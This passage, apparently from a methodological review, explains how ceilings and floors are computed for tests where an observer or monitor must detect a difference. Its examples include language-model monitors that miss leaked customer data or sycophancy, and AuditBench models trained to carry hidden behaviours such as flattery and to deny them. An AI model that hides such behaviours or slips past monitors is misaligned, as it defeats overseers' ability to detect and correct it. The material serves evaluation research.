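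The mixture controls how often there is something to find, but not how hard it is to recognise. A 20-line program that checks whether a value belongs in the requested field reaches the ceiling at every λ. *The Oversight Gap* also includes a version with the same TV in which the leaked value has the right type but is one the benchmark's software favours. Only a monitor with information about which value the software favours could beat chance on that version. Two tests with the same ceiling can therefore require very different information.

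The number of observations is usually the easiest control to change. The next table covers the earlier case of partners that defect in 10% and 30% of rounds, with half of the defections hidden.

| Rounds | 1 | 10 | 50 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible defections needed to answer "30%" | 1 | 1 | 5 | 19 |
| Ceiling on balanced accuracy | 55.0% | 70.1% | 89.2% | 99.3% |

A normal approximation gives about 55 rounds for a 90% ceiling. The exact ceiling is 89.8% at 55 rounds and 90.2% at 56, so reaching 90% takes 56 rounds.

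Longer episodes can't make up for a small λ. If only half of the games labelled "30%" use that rate and the rest use 10%, the ceiling for 200 rounds is 74.6%, and no number of rounds can raise it above 75%. Longer episodes can also test memory, since an observer may lose track of the early rounds.

Hiding more of the defections lowers the ceiling. At ten rounds, the ceiling is 70.1% with half of them hidden, 63.9% with 80% hidden and 58.3% with 90% hidden. With every defection visible, the ceiling reaches 90% in only 24 rounds.

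Noise adds false evidence rather than removing true evidence. Suppose half of the defections are hidden, and noise makes one in ten rounds that would have looked like cooperation show a false defection. The noise makes a visible defection only 1.6 times as likely from the worse partner, instead of three times. This lowers the ceiling for ten rounds from 70.1% to 64.2%, and reaching 90% takes roughly 120 rounds.

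Two settings with nearly the same ceiling can favour different observers. An observer that answers "30%" after any visible defection reaches the 63.9% ceiling when 80% of defections are hidden. In the noisy game, the same rule scores 57.0% against a ceiling of 64.2%, because the observer should wait for a second defection before giving that answer. A researcher who changes several controls at once can't tell which of them changed the gap between an observer's score and the ceiling.

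### A few large differences or many small ones

A difference can also be rare within an episode. For example, an agent might change its answers on one narrow topic and otherwise behave as before. Bridgeford and Helm simulated this to see how well their test would work in this case.

Each agent answers the same questions several times on both dates. The test converts the answers to embeddings, averages the repeated answers, and places all the agents on a map where distance reflects how much their answers differ. The test statistic is the distance an agent moved between the dates. The test repeatedly shuffles the agent's answers between the dates to find out how far the agent could have moved by chance.

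In Bridgeford and Helm's simulation, 25 agents each answered 20 questions 25 times. In one series, every affected question changed by the same amount, so the total change grew with the number of affected questions. In the other, the changes were larger when fewer questions were affected, which kept the sum of the squared changes constant. The table shows the share of changed agents detected by a version of the test with a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

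| Share of questions affected | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same change per question | 6% | 8% | 12% | 39% | 79% |
| Same total change | 80% | 78% | 70% | 80% | 78% |

The total change determined the detection rate. A change of ordinary size in one question out of 20 was almost undetectable. When that change was about 4.5 times as large, it was as easy to detect as a change of ordinary size in all 20.

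These results don't fit the description's claim that each question changes independently with the stated probability. At 5%, about 36% of runs would then have no changed question, so a detection rate of 80% would be impossible. The simulation probably changed exactly one question.

The sparsity experiment had no oracle, so the result describes this test and not the ceiling. The ceiling would follow the same pattern if the noise were normal and a detector knew which questions had changed. A detector that has to search for the affected questions has a lower ceiling. The contrast with λ is still useful for design. A researcher can compensate for a difference that is rare within every episode by making it larger, but when most episodes contain no difference at all, making it larger in the others can't raise the ceiling above $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\lambda$.

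### Predicting difficulty without running the observer

Some researchers calculate the difficulty of each item from the environment itself. An early example, *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (Pinto, Xue and colleagues, 2021), uses Angry Birds, a video game in which the player shoots birds at pigs protected by structures of wood, ice and stone. The paper studies objects that look normal but have changed physical properties, such as bouncier wood. A player can notice the change only by making the object move.

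The program finds every object that a bird can hit directly and predicts which other objects would then move. It then checks whether the changed object would move in a way that reveals the change. For example, a change in friction shows only when the object slides. The calculation assumes a player who knows the normal physics perfectly and notices any departure from it, so it plays much the same role as an ideal observer.

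The program produces two scores from 0 (easy) to 1 (hard):

- The probabilistic score depends on the share of possible targets that would reveal nothing. If a level has four birds and three of its ten targets would reveal the change, the score is 0.7 divided by 4, or 0.175.
- The best-shot score counts how many shots a player would waste by always choosing the target expected to give the most information. If the first such shot reveals the change, the score is 0.

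Pinto and colleagues averaged the two, which gives about 0.09 for this level. A level where no shot could reveal the change scores 1 on both.

The test of the measure used 100 generated levels for each of three changes, sorted into easy, medium and hard. Twenty people practised on ten normal levels and then played 15 changed levels, once each. For all three changes, the share of players who noticed was highest on the easy levels and lowest on the hard ones. When pigs fell more slowly, everyone noticed on the easy levels and nobody on the hard ones. The number of shots players needed matched the predictions less well. When stone was harder to destroy, players needed fewer shots on the medium levels than on the easy ones.

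The study gives good evidence for the ranking, but not for a ceiling. All 15 test levels contained a change, so the study could not measure false alarms on normal levels, although players had to describe what they noticed. The measure also does not account for the size of the change. An object with twice its normal mass gets the same score as one with three times, although the smaller change may be harder to see. The measure can therefore rank levels without predicting what share of observers will succeed.

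A later test from the same group shows how a design can make detection too easy. In *NovPhy*, Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) applied eight kinds of novelty to five physical situations, such as rolling and falling, giving 40 types of changed task. They mainly wanted to measure adaptation, so they made the usual solution fail when the novelty appeared. They point out that this makes detection trivial, because an agent only has to notice that its usual solution fails. CartPole has the opposite problem, since an agent can keep the pole balanced without noticing that gravity has changed.

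Gamage and colleagues suggest testing detection in separate trials where the same solution works before and after the change. This removes the simplest cue, but the researcher would still have to confirm that the change affects what the agent observes.

### Finding the floor with random play

A floor calculated from chance can be too low if the scoring rules give credit for behaviour that needs no evidence. Fernandez and colleagues measured the floor by running a program that presses random valid keys. Over ten runs on each of their ten tasks, the program averaged 31.3 out of 100, partly because the score includes points for finishing, which it always does. A model that scores 35 might therefore have shown very little of the behaviour the benchmark is meant to measure.

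Random play also exposed faulty tests. In a repeated game of cooperation and defection, any agent that cooperated even once originally passed one of the tests. Fernandez and colleagues replaced it with a test of whether the agent cooperates more than half the time after its opponent has cooperated. In a game about combining elements, they made two tests stricter and dropped a third that random play passed mechanically. After these changes, the random program passed each test in fewer than half of its sessions.

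An agent that always cooperates ignores its opponent's moves, as a random player does, but it still passes the new cooperation test. Every session with enough data passed that test, but only one allowed a comparison of how the agent responded to cooperation and to defection. Most of the agents that passed may therefore have cooperated throughout. The floor should be the best score from a set of fixed rules that includes random play.

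An observer can also score below the floor. All four models in the main study did so on a foraging task, where they had to decide when to leave a patch with dwindling rewards. They stayed in 96% of decisions and scored worse than if they had chosen at random.

At the other extreme, some tests had too few trials to detect anything. One measured whether agents, like people, prefer to save pedestrians who are crossing legally. In the original human data, people chose the lawful group 68% of the time, but each session had only six relevant trials. An agent has to choose the lawful group all six times to pass at the 5% level, so an agent with the human preference would pass only about one time in ten. Fernandez and colleagues calculate that detecting this preference four times out of five would take about 50 trials. They removed another test with only four trials because even a perfect result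 could not pass.

### Raising the difficulty as models improve

A test that is suitably difficult today may be trivial for the next generation of models. Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) address this in *EnactToM* by generating new tasks from the ones current models fail. Their benchmark has 300 tasks in a simulated household, where agents have private information and can exchange only a few messages. To succeed, an agent has to work out what its partners know and act on it.

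A coding agent writes each task, and software checks that the goal is well formed and requires the intended depth of reasoning about others' knowledge. Juneja and colleagues also run the task with all private information revealed to every agent, and reject the task if the agents fail. This state oracle shows that agents can complete the household task when they know everything, but not how often they could succeed with only their own information and a limited number of messages. The tested agents get twice the turns and messages of this baseline run, which helps but doesn't establish a ceiling.

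Old tasks serve as examples for new ones. For the standard set, 80% of the examples are tasks that the target models (GPT-5.4, Sonnet and DeepSeek-v3.2) failed, and for the hard set, 90%. The table shows average results, in percent, for four of the seven models tested. The belief questions come at the end of an episode and ask each agent directly what another agent knows.

| Model | Tasks solved, standard | Tasks solved, hard | Belief questions, standard | Belief questions, hard |
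|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 6.7 | 27.5 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 4.2 | 27.5 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 17.5 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 34.2 | 52.5 |

No model solved any hard task in all three of its runs, but this headline result adds little to the low averages. A model with a 6.7% chance of solving each task would solve only about one task in 3,300 three times in a row. Gemini-Pro solved 20% of the hard tasks at least once, so those tasks are possible under test conditions. But these four models average between 3.3% and 6.7% on the hard set, which leaves little room for them to differ. The standard set separates them much better.

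All four models answered the belief questions more accurately on the hard set, and the scores of Gemini-Pro and GPT-5.4 more than doubled. The hard set may therefore not be harder in every way. Choosing examples by whether models failed to act correctly seems to have changed more than the tasks' difficulty.

### Whether tuning selects what a model happens to fail

One objection to this approach is that tuning a test on the models it evaluates will favour items those models happen to fail, which would exaggerate their weaknesses compared with other models.

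Suppose observers A and B each answer 70% of a large set of items correctly. A has a lasting quirk that makes it fail 20% of the items every time, and it answers 87.5% of the rest correctly. A researcher runs A once and keeps only the items it failed. On a fresh run of those items, A scores 29%, because a third of its failures were bad luck and the rest were due to the quirk. If B's weaknesses are unrelated to A's, B still scores 70%, so the test makes B look far better even though the two are equally good on the full set. Rerunning A removes the effect of luck, but the selected items still overrepresent those that A's quirk makes it fail.

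Selecting individual episodes also invalidates the ceiling. In the half-hidden partner game, suppose the researcher keeps only the games that the best rule gets wrong. Every remaining game with a visible defection then has the better partner, and every game without one has the worse partner. The best rule scores 0% on these games, and the opposite rule scores 100%. The 70.1% ceiling no longer applies because the selection has changed how the evidence relates to the label.

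A researcher avoids this problem by tuning the settings that generate the episodes, such as the defection rates or the number of rounds, and then drawing fresh episodes for the test. The ceiling for the chosen settings remains valid. Fresh episodes also keep the researcher from reporting a score that was selected because it was low by chance. If an observer's true score is 70% at each of 20 settings, and the researcher tries 200 games at each, the lowest of the 20 scores will be about 64% on average. Reporting that score would overstate the observer's shortfall by about six points.

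Testing on fresh episodes doesn't remove a bias towards settings where one observer is weak. The *EnactToM* results are compatible with such a bias but don't prove it. GPT-5.4, a target model, solved far fewer standard tasks than the two Gemini models, which weren't targets. But o3 wasn't a target either, and it did worse than GPT-5.4. The generator also writes new tasks instead of reusing the failed ones, which should weaken the effect. A direct test would generate one set of tasks from GPT-5.4's failures and another from Gemini's, and check whether the ranking changes.

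Tuning the difficulty can also favour one method. Bridgeford and Helm made most of their simulations very noisy because their test otherwise detected even tiny changes almost every time. This was a sensible way to avoid a trivial test, and they ran an oracle at the same settings. But they chose the range that was informative for their own method, and a rival that needs a stronger signal would look worse there than over the full curve.

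### Tuning on an oracle, on held-out models or on people

An oracle is the safest basis for setting the ceiling, because no observer's mistakes influence the choice. For instance, the researcher can pick settings that give a ceiling of 85% and check that counting and other fixed rules stay near 50%. The game with one defection in every two rounds meets both conditions. But an oracle doesn't show whether real observers' scores will spread out between the floor and the ceiling. They might all score 50% because the pattern is too unusual for any of them to look for.

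Held-out models, which take part in the pilot but not in the final comparison, can reveal this. They reduce the selection effect only if their weaknesses differ from those of the tested models. In the earlier example, suppose A is held out and B shares half of A's quirks because both come from the same developer. On the items that A failed, B would score about 55%, while an equally good but unrelated model would score 70%. It is therefore better to use held-out models from several developers and to check that leaving any one of them out of the pilot doesn't change the ranking.

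Human performance is a reference that doesn't change with each new model, and when people succeed, it shows that the evidence is both present and usable. But the comparison requires people and the agent to observe the same thing. In the moving-dots task, a person sees the motion but an agent may see a still image, so tuning the task to be informative for people might leave the difference invisible to the agent. Human results from another version of a test are also an uncertain guide. Most of the human reference values in *CogArena* come from earlier studies, and no participants have completed the benchmark's own versions. Fernandez and colleagues suspect that their picture-recognition task is easier than the original, which would make the agents look better than they should.

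A researcher can combine the three references by using the oracle and the fixed rules to determine the range of settings, and a pilot with people or held-out models to find where in that range observers differ. The researcher then fixes the settings before testing the models of interest, and reports results at several strengths so that the conclusion doesn't depend on a single choice of difficulty. If a new model later reaches the ceiling at every strength, the researcher can change the settings and recalculate the ceiling without looking at which episodes the model failed.

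## What a score below the ceiling shows

If an observer scores reliably below the ceiling, its observations contained evidence that it didn't turn into correct answers. It may have lacked the background knowledge to recognise that evidence, or had the knowledge and not applied it. These failures need different remedies, and the ceiling alone doesn't show which one occurred.

### Three parts of the distance from a perfect score

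*The Oversight Gap*, a single-author preprint, separates them by adding a second, lower ceiling. The analyst first decides which detectors count as available to the observer. Call this class $\mathcal H$. Each detector in it answers "changed" to some set of streams $A$, and the best of them achieves

$$\mathrm{TV}_{\mathcal H}=\sup_{A\in\mathcal A_{\mathcal H}}[P_1(A)-P_0(A)]$$

where $\mathcal A_{\mathcal H}$ contains the sets that detectors in the class can produce. The ceiling for the class is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\mathrm{TV}_{\mathcal H}$, by the same proof as for the full ceiling. For an observer in the class with balanced accuracy $B$, the distance from a perfect score is then

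$$1-B=\underbrace{\tfrac12-\tfrac12\mathrm{TV}}_{\text{irreducible}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12(\mathrm{TV}-\mathrm{TV}_{\mathcal H})}_{\text{knowledge}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12+\tfrac12\mathrm{TV}_{\mathcal H}-B}_{\text{utilisation}}$$

The irreducible part consists of errors that every detector would make with this stream. The knowledge part is what a detector outside the observer's class could gain, for example by using a fact that the observer had no way to know. The utilisation part is what the observer could have gained by using a better detector from its own class. The shortfall is the sum of the knowledge and utilisation parts.

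In the game where both types of partner defect once in each pair of rounds and one type favours the second round, the ceiling after 20 rounds is 85.4%. An observer scoring 60% would be 40 points below a perfect score.

| Detectors counted as available | Ceiling for the class | Irreducible | Knowledge | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All detectors | 85.4% | 14.6 | 0 | 25.4 |
| Those that use only the last two rounds | 65.0% | 14.6 | 20.4 | 5.0 |
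| Only the rule that the observer followed | 60.0% | 14.6 | 25.4 | 0 |

Only the irreducible part is the same in every row. An analyst can make the utilisation part equal to the whole shortfall or to zero by choosing a different class. The formula also assigns every restriction to "knowledge", even when the cause is a short memory or too little computing time. The split is therefore informative only if the analyst defines the class before scoring and can justify it.

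A score can show that a class of detectors is too narrow to include the observer. Detectors that only count defections can't exceed 50% in this game, so an observer that reliably scores 60% must be using something else.

### Nine monitors below a known ceiling

*The Oversight Gap* applies the split to its nine language-model monitors, which read one session at a time and approve or block it. The sessions come from the paper's graded test on 40 kinds of personal detail. In that test, a leaked value has an obviously wrong type with probability λ, and the ceiling is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\lambda$.

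At λ = 0, all nine models scored about 50%. This is the best possible score, so it isn't evidence of a weakness in the models. At λ = 1, the 20-line program that checks whether a value belongs in its field scored 100%. The models averaged 60.9%, and the best reached 70%.

The preprint attributes the whole 39.1-point shortfall to utilisation. It assumes that the models have rough knowledge of what belongs in each field, so the class of available detectors includes one that scores 100%. In the version where only the software's favoured value reveals the leak, the ceiling is also 100%, but the models averaged 49.8%, and the preprint attributes that shortfall to a lack of knowledge. Both attributions rest on an argument about the models' knowledge, since nobody measured $\mathrm{TV}_{\mathcal H}$ directly.

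One partial test is to instruct the monitor to check whether the value is the right kind for the field, and to block the session if it isn't. Seven models completed the test with and without this instruction. At λ = 1, their average rose from 58.9% without it to 83.8% with it, which closed 61% of the shortfall. At λ = 0, the average stayed at chance, as it had to.

The preprint concludes that the shortfall is mostly not a lack of capability. The result shows that the models could often recognise a mismatch when told to look for one. But the instruction also tells them that a mismatch means the value came from another customer. The original prompt only describes the monitor's role and asks whether the session is safe to release, so a model could have noticed the mismatch and taken it for a harmless error. If we treat the link between mismatches and leaks as something the models didn't know,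 the 24.9-point gain counts as a gain in knowledge rather than utilisation.

The scores also don't separate poor discrimination from poorly chosen thresholds. Several of the more capable models gave the same verdict on almost every session, which produces a balanced accuracy near 50% even if a model would rate some sessions as more suspicious than others. Asking for those ratings and calculating their AUROC would show how well the models discriminate. The models also had little room to reason before answering, because they were asked for only a verdict, with a limit of 40 tokens.

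Even with the extra instruction, the seven models remained 16.2 points below the ceiling. The preprint does not establish whether the cause is limited capability or another missing instruction. It found no relationship between a model's general capability and its shortfall, but a sample of nine is only large enough to detect a strong one.

The models range from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so their scores don't describe current systems, although the ceilings still apply to them.

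### Imagined and executed second runs

When the TV is zero, a monitor needs more evidence, such as a replay of the request with the other customer's data changed.

*The Oversight Gap* tests whether a monitor can get the same benefit by imagining the second run, and whether the monitor needs an explicit rule to block the session if the two values differ. The table shows average balanced accuracy.

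| Evidence | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One session | 50.5% | 50.4% (second run imagined) |
| An executed second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The customer's true value | 68.2% | 100% |

Imagining the second run didn't help, as the data-processing inequality predicts. 62% of the time, the models repeated the value they had already seen, and their prediction matched the real second run only 1.2% of the time. The 1.2% figure presumably covers only leaking sessions, because repeating the value would be correct in a clean session.

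When the models repeated the value, they followed the rule and approved the session 97% of the time. When they invented a different value, the rule required them to block the session, but they did so only 15% of the time. They were right to distrust the discrepancy, since they had made it up. Yet when the preprint's experiment included an option to say that they couldn't verify the session, they chose it only 12.6% of the time, although nothing in the session could justify either verdict.

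A monitor can still fail to use the extra evidence it is given. All six models that received both the customer's true value and the rule scored 100%, so they could compare two values. One of those models scored 49% when it received the true value without the rule.

With more runs, the monitors stayed at the ceiling. In this experiment, a leaking assistant draws each stated value at random from four possibilities, so all $k$ runs give the same value with probability $4^{1-k}$. The ceiling is therefore

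$$1-\tfrac12\cdot4^{1-k}$$

or 87.5%, 99.2% and almost 100% for two, four and eight runs. Monitors that were told to compare only the stated values scored 88.4%, 99.3% and 99.8%. The small excess for two runs is compatible with chance.

The limit on a single session also held for sycophancy, which means agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe. A second run in which the user takes the opposite view shows sycophancy if the assistant changes its verdict. The preprint included only sessions where the verdict agreed with the user, which made sycophantic and honest sessions identical. Monitors scored 49.6% on one session and 50.2% with an imagined second run.

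The remedy was less dependable. With an executed second run and the rule, models averaged 83.9% but ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o's score fell from 99% without the rule to 89% with it.

Longer sessions also lowered some models' scores. Monitors that read one session stayed at chance whether it had 2 turns or 64. When models were given an executed second run and the rule, five of the seven held steady or improved as sessions grew, but the other two lost up to 39 points. The second run still revealed the leak, so those two models had become worse at using the evidence.

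### Naming what to check with newer models

Newer models also do better when someone names the thing to check. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, October 2026 preprint) tested eight models with web search, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each test case concerns a person who died or left office after the model's training data ended. A direct question might be whether the computer scientist Tony Hoare is alive. The indirect version is a request for veteran British computer scientists who could write a new foreword, and the model fails if it suggests Hoare.

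For deaths, nearly every high-effort configuration answered at least 96.5% of the direct questions correctly. When the models used their own search tools, accuracy on the indirect requests was lower by a median of 27.5 points at high effort and 40.5 points at low effort. The drops were smaller for people who had left office, at 15.0 and 18.7 points.

The direct score gives a good idea of what was possible, though it isn't a computed ceiling. An agent could draft its list, ask the direct question about each name and remove anyone it identifies as dead. It would then exclude the dead person about as often as it answers the direct question correctly.

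Most failures on requests about deaths happened because the agent never checked. This explained more than 75% of those failures in 13 of 15 configurations with a shared search tool. The three-part split doesn't cover these failures well, because it takes the observation stream as given and these agents never collected the evidence. The relevant ceiling is the one for an observer that chooses its actions. At low effort, GPT-5.4 didn't search on 58.5% of the indirect requests about deaths. At high effort, it searched on 97.5% of them and did better than every other model.

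Phukan and colleagues keep a request only if the model, with search turned off, names the person every time. The model is therefore unlikely to omit the person by chance. But search results may suggest other candidates, and an agent could then omit the person without learning of the death. If so, the indirect scores may be too high, and the real drop may be larger than the reported one.

Sometimes the observer needs more evidence rather than a better instruction. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, an October preprint from the company Hosho, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked three language models to find errors in text written from a source document. Without the source, the models' balanced accuracy was between 56.5% and 58.7%, even though the most expensive model cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Accuracy rose to between 77.5% and 79.5% when the models were given the source.

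The source therefore changed the score by about 20 points, and the choice of judge changed it by about 2. Kumar and colleagues didn't compute a ceiling, so we can't say how much of the remaining 20 points the judges could have gained. Some errors may be impossible to identify even with the source, and some of the human labels may be wrong.

### Diagnosing a problem and responding to it

Many tests score an observer by the results of its actions, so it can notice the difference and still lose points. In *STOCKTAKE*, a July preprint, Deb and Krishnan (2026) try to measure noticing and acting separately. A language model manages an electronics importer's stock for 26 weeks. The importer's costs depend on six hidden factors: demand, a supplier's reliability, freight rates, port congestion, product quality and conditions at the Suez Canal.

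The model receives only weekly symptoms, such as how long ships wait at the port. Some are ambiguous, because a false alarm at the canal produces the same drop in ship counts as the first week of a real closure. Each week, the model orders stock and writes down its reasons. Sea freight normally costs $4 per unit and takes three weeks, air freight costs $15 and takes one, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20.

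The model's actions don't affect the hidden factors, so every policy tested on the same random seed faces the same events and symptoms. The floor is a simple rule that ignores the symptoms and orders enough to bring the total stock, including orders in transit, up to a fixed level. The oracle uses a Bayes filter to estimate the state of each hidden factor from the weekly symptoms. It then samples about 200 possible futures and takes the cheapest action from a short list.

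The skill score puts the model's total cost on a scale between these two references:

$$\text{skill}=\frac{C_{\text{floor}}-C_{\text{model}}}{C_{\text{floor}}-C_{\text{oracle}}}$$

On one seed, the floor cost $9,101, the oracle $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Sonnet 5 therefore closed $562 of the $2,169 gap between the floor and the oracle, a skill of 0.26. The next table covers 200 episodes, with four models playing 50 seeds each.

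| Model | Hidden problems named | Average skill | Seeds where it beat the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

The models identified similar shares of the problems, usually in the week the problems began, but their costs differed greatly. Two of the models did worse on average than a rule that ignores every symptom.

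Deb and Krishnan gave their oracle only the agent's observations to avoid a weakness of state oracles, which read hidden values from the simulator. The reference policy in RetailBench, an earlier test with a simulated shop, is a state oracle. An agent can fall short of a state oracle because it lacks the hidden values or because it uses its own observations badly, and the score doesn't show which. If an agent falls short of Deb and Krishnan's oracle, the lack of hidden values can't be the reason.

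This argument is sound, but Deb and Krishnan also attribute the remaining shortfall to how the models act on their beliefs rather than how they form them. The oracle can't establish that, because an agent that misread every symptom would also have low skill, even though the symptoms were available to it. The evidence that the models diagnosed the problems correctly comes from their written reasons.

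That evidence is incomplete. The share of problems named is a hit rate, so an agent that named all six factors every week would score 100%. Naming a problem also doesn't show that the model has judged how severe it is or how long it is likely to last. The measure can also understate what a model knows, because a model may recognise a problem without writing it down.

Deb and Krishnan disclose that the oracle has an advantage too, because it uses the simulator's true parameters while the models get only a verbal description of how the factors behave. One parameter, for example, is the 85% chance that port congestion continues each week, up to a fixed limit. A model that correctly identifies congestion still has to estimate how long it will last without that figure. Part of the models' shortfall may therefore come from not having the parameters. Deb and Krishnan could test this by putting the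 parameters in the prompt, or by building an oracle that starts out uncertain about them.

The models have one advantage over the oracle. They can buy reports that reveal the true state of the canal or the supplier, and the oracle never does. The oracle also chooses from a short list of actions, so it isn't optimal. Of 196 scored runs, 33 cost less than the oracle's average on the same seed, so a skill of 1 isn't a ceiling.

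Individual runs give clearer evidence of poor decisions. In one, Claude Sonnet 5 recognised that the port was congested and stopped ordering by sea, even though it had no stock left. It treated the 104 units in transit as enough, although the congestion was delaying them. The oracle kept placing modest orders, which arrived once the port cleared. In another run, when a canal closed for two weeks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro fixed its freight rate for four weeks, bought air freight and ordered 80 more units. It already had 117 in transit and sold about 20 a week.

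A simpler measure of failure to act is harder to interpret. The four models ran out of stock in 24–34% of the weeks in which they had correctly diagnosed a problem, but in only 11–19% of the weeks in which they had missed one. Deb and Krishnan point out that severe problems are both easier to notice and harder to handle. A shortage can also result from an order placed weeks earlier. Comparing the models' shortages with the oracle's in the same weeks would help show how many were avoidable.

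A more direct test would give each model the oracle's probabilities for the hidden factors. If its costs fell, poor inference was part of the problem. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents in other tasks made better decisions when given accurate, hand-built beliefs about the current state. We therefore shouldn't conclude from the inventory task that inference no longer limits language models in general.

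Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, an October preprint, divide an agent's loss using its estimated beliefs. Let $q$ be the agent's belief about the state $s$, and $V(s,a)$ the value of action $a$ in that state. The expected loss from an action is the sum of

$$R=\max_{a'}\mathbb E_q[V(s,a')]-\mathbb E_q[V(s,a)]$$

$$I=\mathbb E_q\big[\max_{a'}V(s,a')\big]-\max_{a'}\mathbb E_q[V(s,a')]$$

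$R$ is the loss from not choosing the best action given the belief. $I$ is what the agent could expect to gain from learning the true state before it acts. Suppose finding the exit is worth 1, and an agent that is 70% sure the exit is on the left goes right. Going left has an expected value of 0.7 and going right has 0.3, so $R$ is 0.4. If the agent knew where the exit was, it would get 1 instead of the 0.7 it could expect from going left, so $I$ is 0.3. The expected loss is the sum of the two, 0.7.

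Okcu and colleagues measured both quantities for gpt-oss-20b over 3,194 decisions in a small grid world. Reasoning before acting reduced the average $R$ from 0.467 to 0.268, but $I$ rose from 0.214 to 0.314. The model's actions thus became more consistent with its estimated beliefs, while those beliefs seemed to become less certain.

The estimates come from probes of the model's internal activity, and these probes may measure the model's beliefs poorly. After the model had reasoned, the probe identified its exact position in only 13.1% of new states, although the whole grid was visible. The observation stream left no uncertainty about the state, so $I$ doesn't measure missing evidence here. It may reflect confusion in the model or the limits of the probe.

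### Known behaviours without a computed ceiling

In many tests, the researcher knows the correct answer but can't calculate a ceiling. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter the user, for instance, and others favour Russian interests when discussing policy. The team also trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked.

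Before testing any auditor, Sheshadri and colleagues checked that the behaviours were present by giving each model 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour. Every model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did, so an auditor that found nothing had missed a behaviour that was present.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It chatted with a target model, using one extra tool in most configurations, and then listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was correct. The table shows some of the average results.

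| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus automatically generated texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus summaries from Petri, another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to the target's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Some tools that produced useful evidence when tested alone gave the agent little or no benefit. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". One reason is that the agent didn't use the tools enough. In the manual version of one tool, the agent had to write the texts for the target to continue, and in two thirds of the runs it never did so. Some behaviours that the automatic version reliably found turned up in only about 15% of runs with the manual version. Both versions give the same kind of access to the target, so the agent could have obtained the evidence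 with the manual version too.

In other runs, the agent had the evidence but misread it. The Petri summaries for one model described it growing more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agent took this for flattery. The changes meant to make targets more honest also misled the agent, because they often caused targets to confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent time investigating those instead.

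Newer models may have similar difficulties. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 as monitors of other agents' decisions, and found that better evidence retrieval sometimes came with worse interpretation of the decision.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran two tests on the tools' output that can help separate knowledge from utilisation. In the first, Claude Haiku 4.5, the model behind the agent, received all of a tool's output at once and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. If it succeeded, the model could infer the behaviour from that evidence, so an agent that failed with the same evidence had not used it well. In the second, a model that had been told the behaviour judged whether the output pointed to it. Success in this test proves less, because a clue may be obvious only to a model that already knows the answer. Both tests used output from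 fixed prompts, and this could differ from the output the agent saw.

When the behaviours are known, a researcher can count misses and compare tools on the same targets, but can't tell from this alone what share of the misses was avoidable. One target gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. An auditor that never claims to work there may see only ordinary conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues note in a post about the benchmark that an agent can't identify a behaviour it never observes.

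Another tool got round this by having the target write messages as if it were the user. Some of these messages mentioned working at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to test that case. The agent then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the target and 14 of 16 on another. Such a success proves that the evidence could be obtained with that tool, but a failure with a different tool does not prove that the evidence was unobtainable with it.

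The success rates also lack a measured floor, which is the rate an auditor would reach without examining any model. An auditor that always submitted the same ten guesses would succeed 29% of the time if those guesses included four of the 14 behaviours. The test also can't show how often the auditor would report a hidden behaviour in a normal model, because all 56 targets had one.

The same uncertainty affects tests with current models. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents explore an environment whose rules later change. The agents gave identical descriptions of the rules before and after the change in 36.3% of eligible episodes, and GPT-6-Luna did so in 65.6%. Because the rules had changed, these descriptions missed something, but the agents may never have taken an action that revealed the change.

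A researcher could investigate by saving the agents' complete observation streams. For the hidden behaviours, these would be the auditor's conversations with each target and with control models that had the same kind of training but no implanted behaviour. A trained oracle could then try to tell the two sets apart. If it succeeded on new conversations where the auditor had failed, and a check found no leakage, that would mean the auditor had overlooked evidence. If strong oracles also failed, the researcher could try prompts known to trigger the behaviour.
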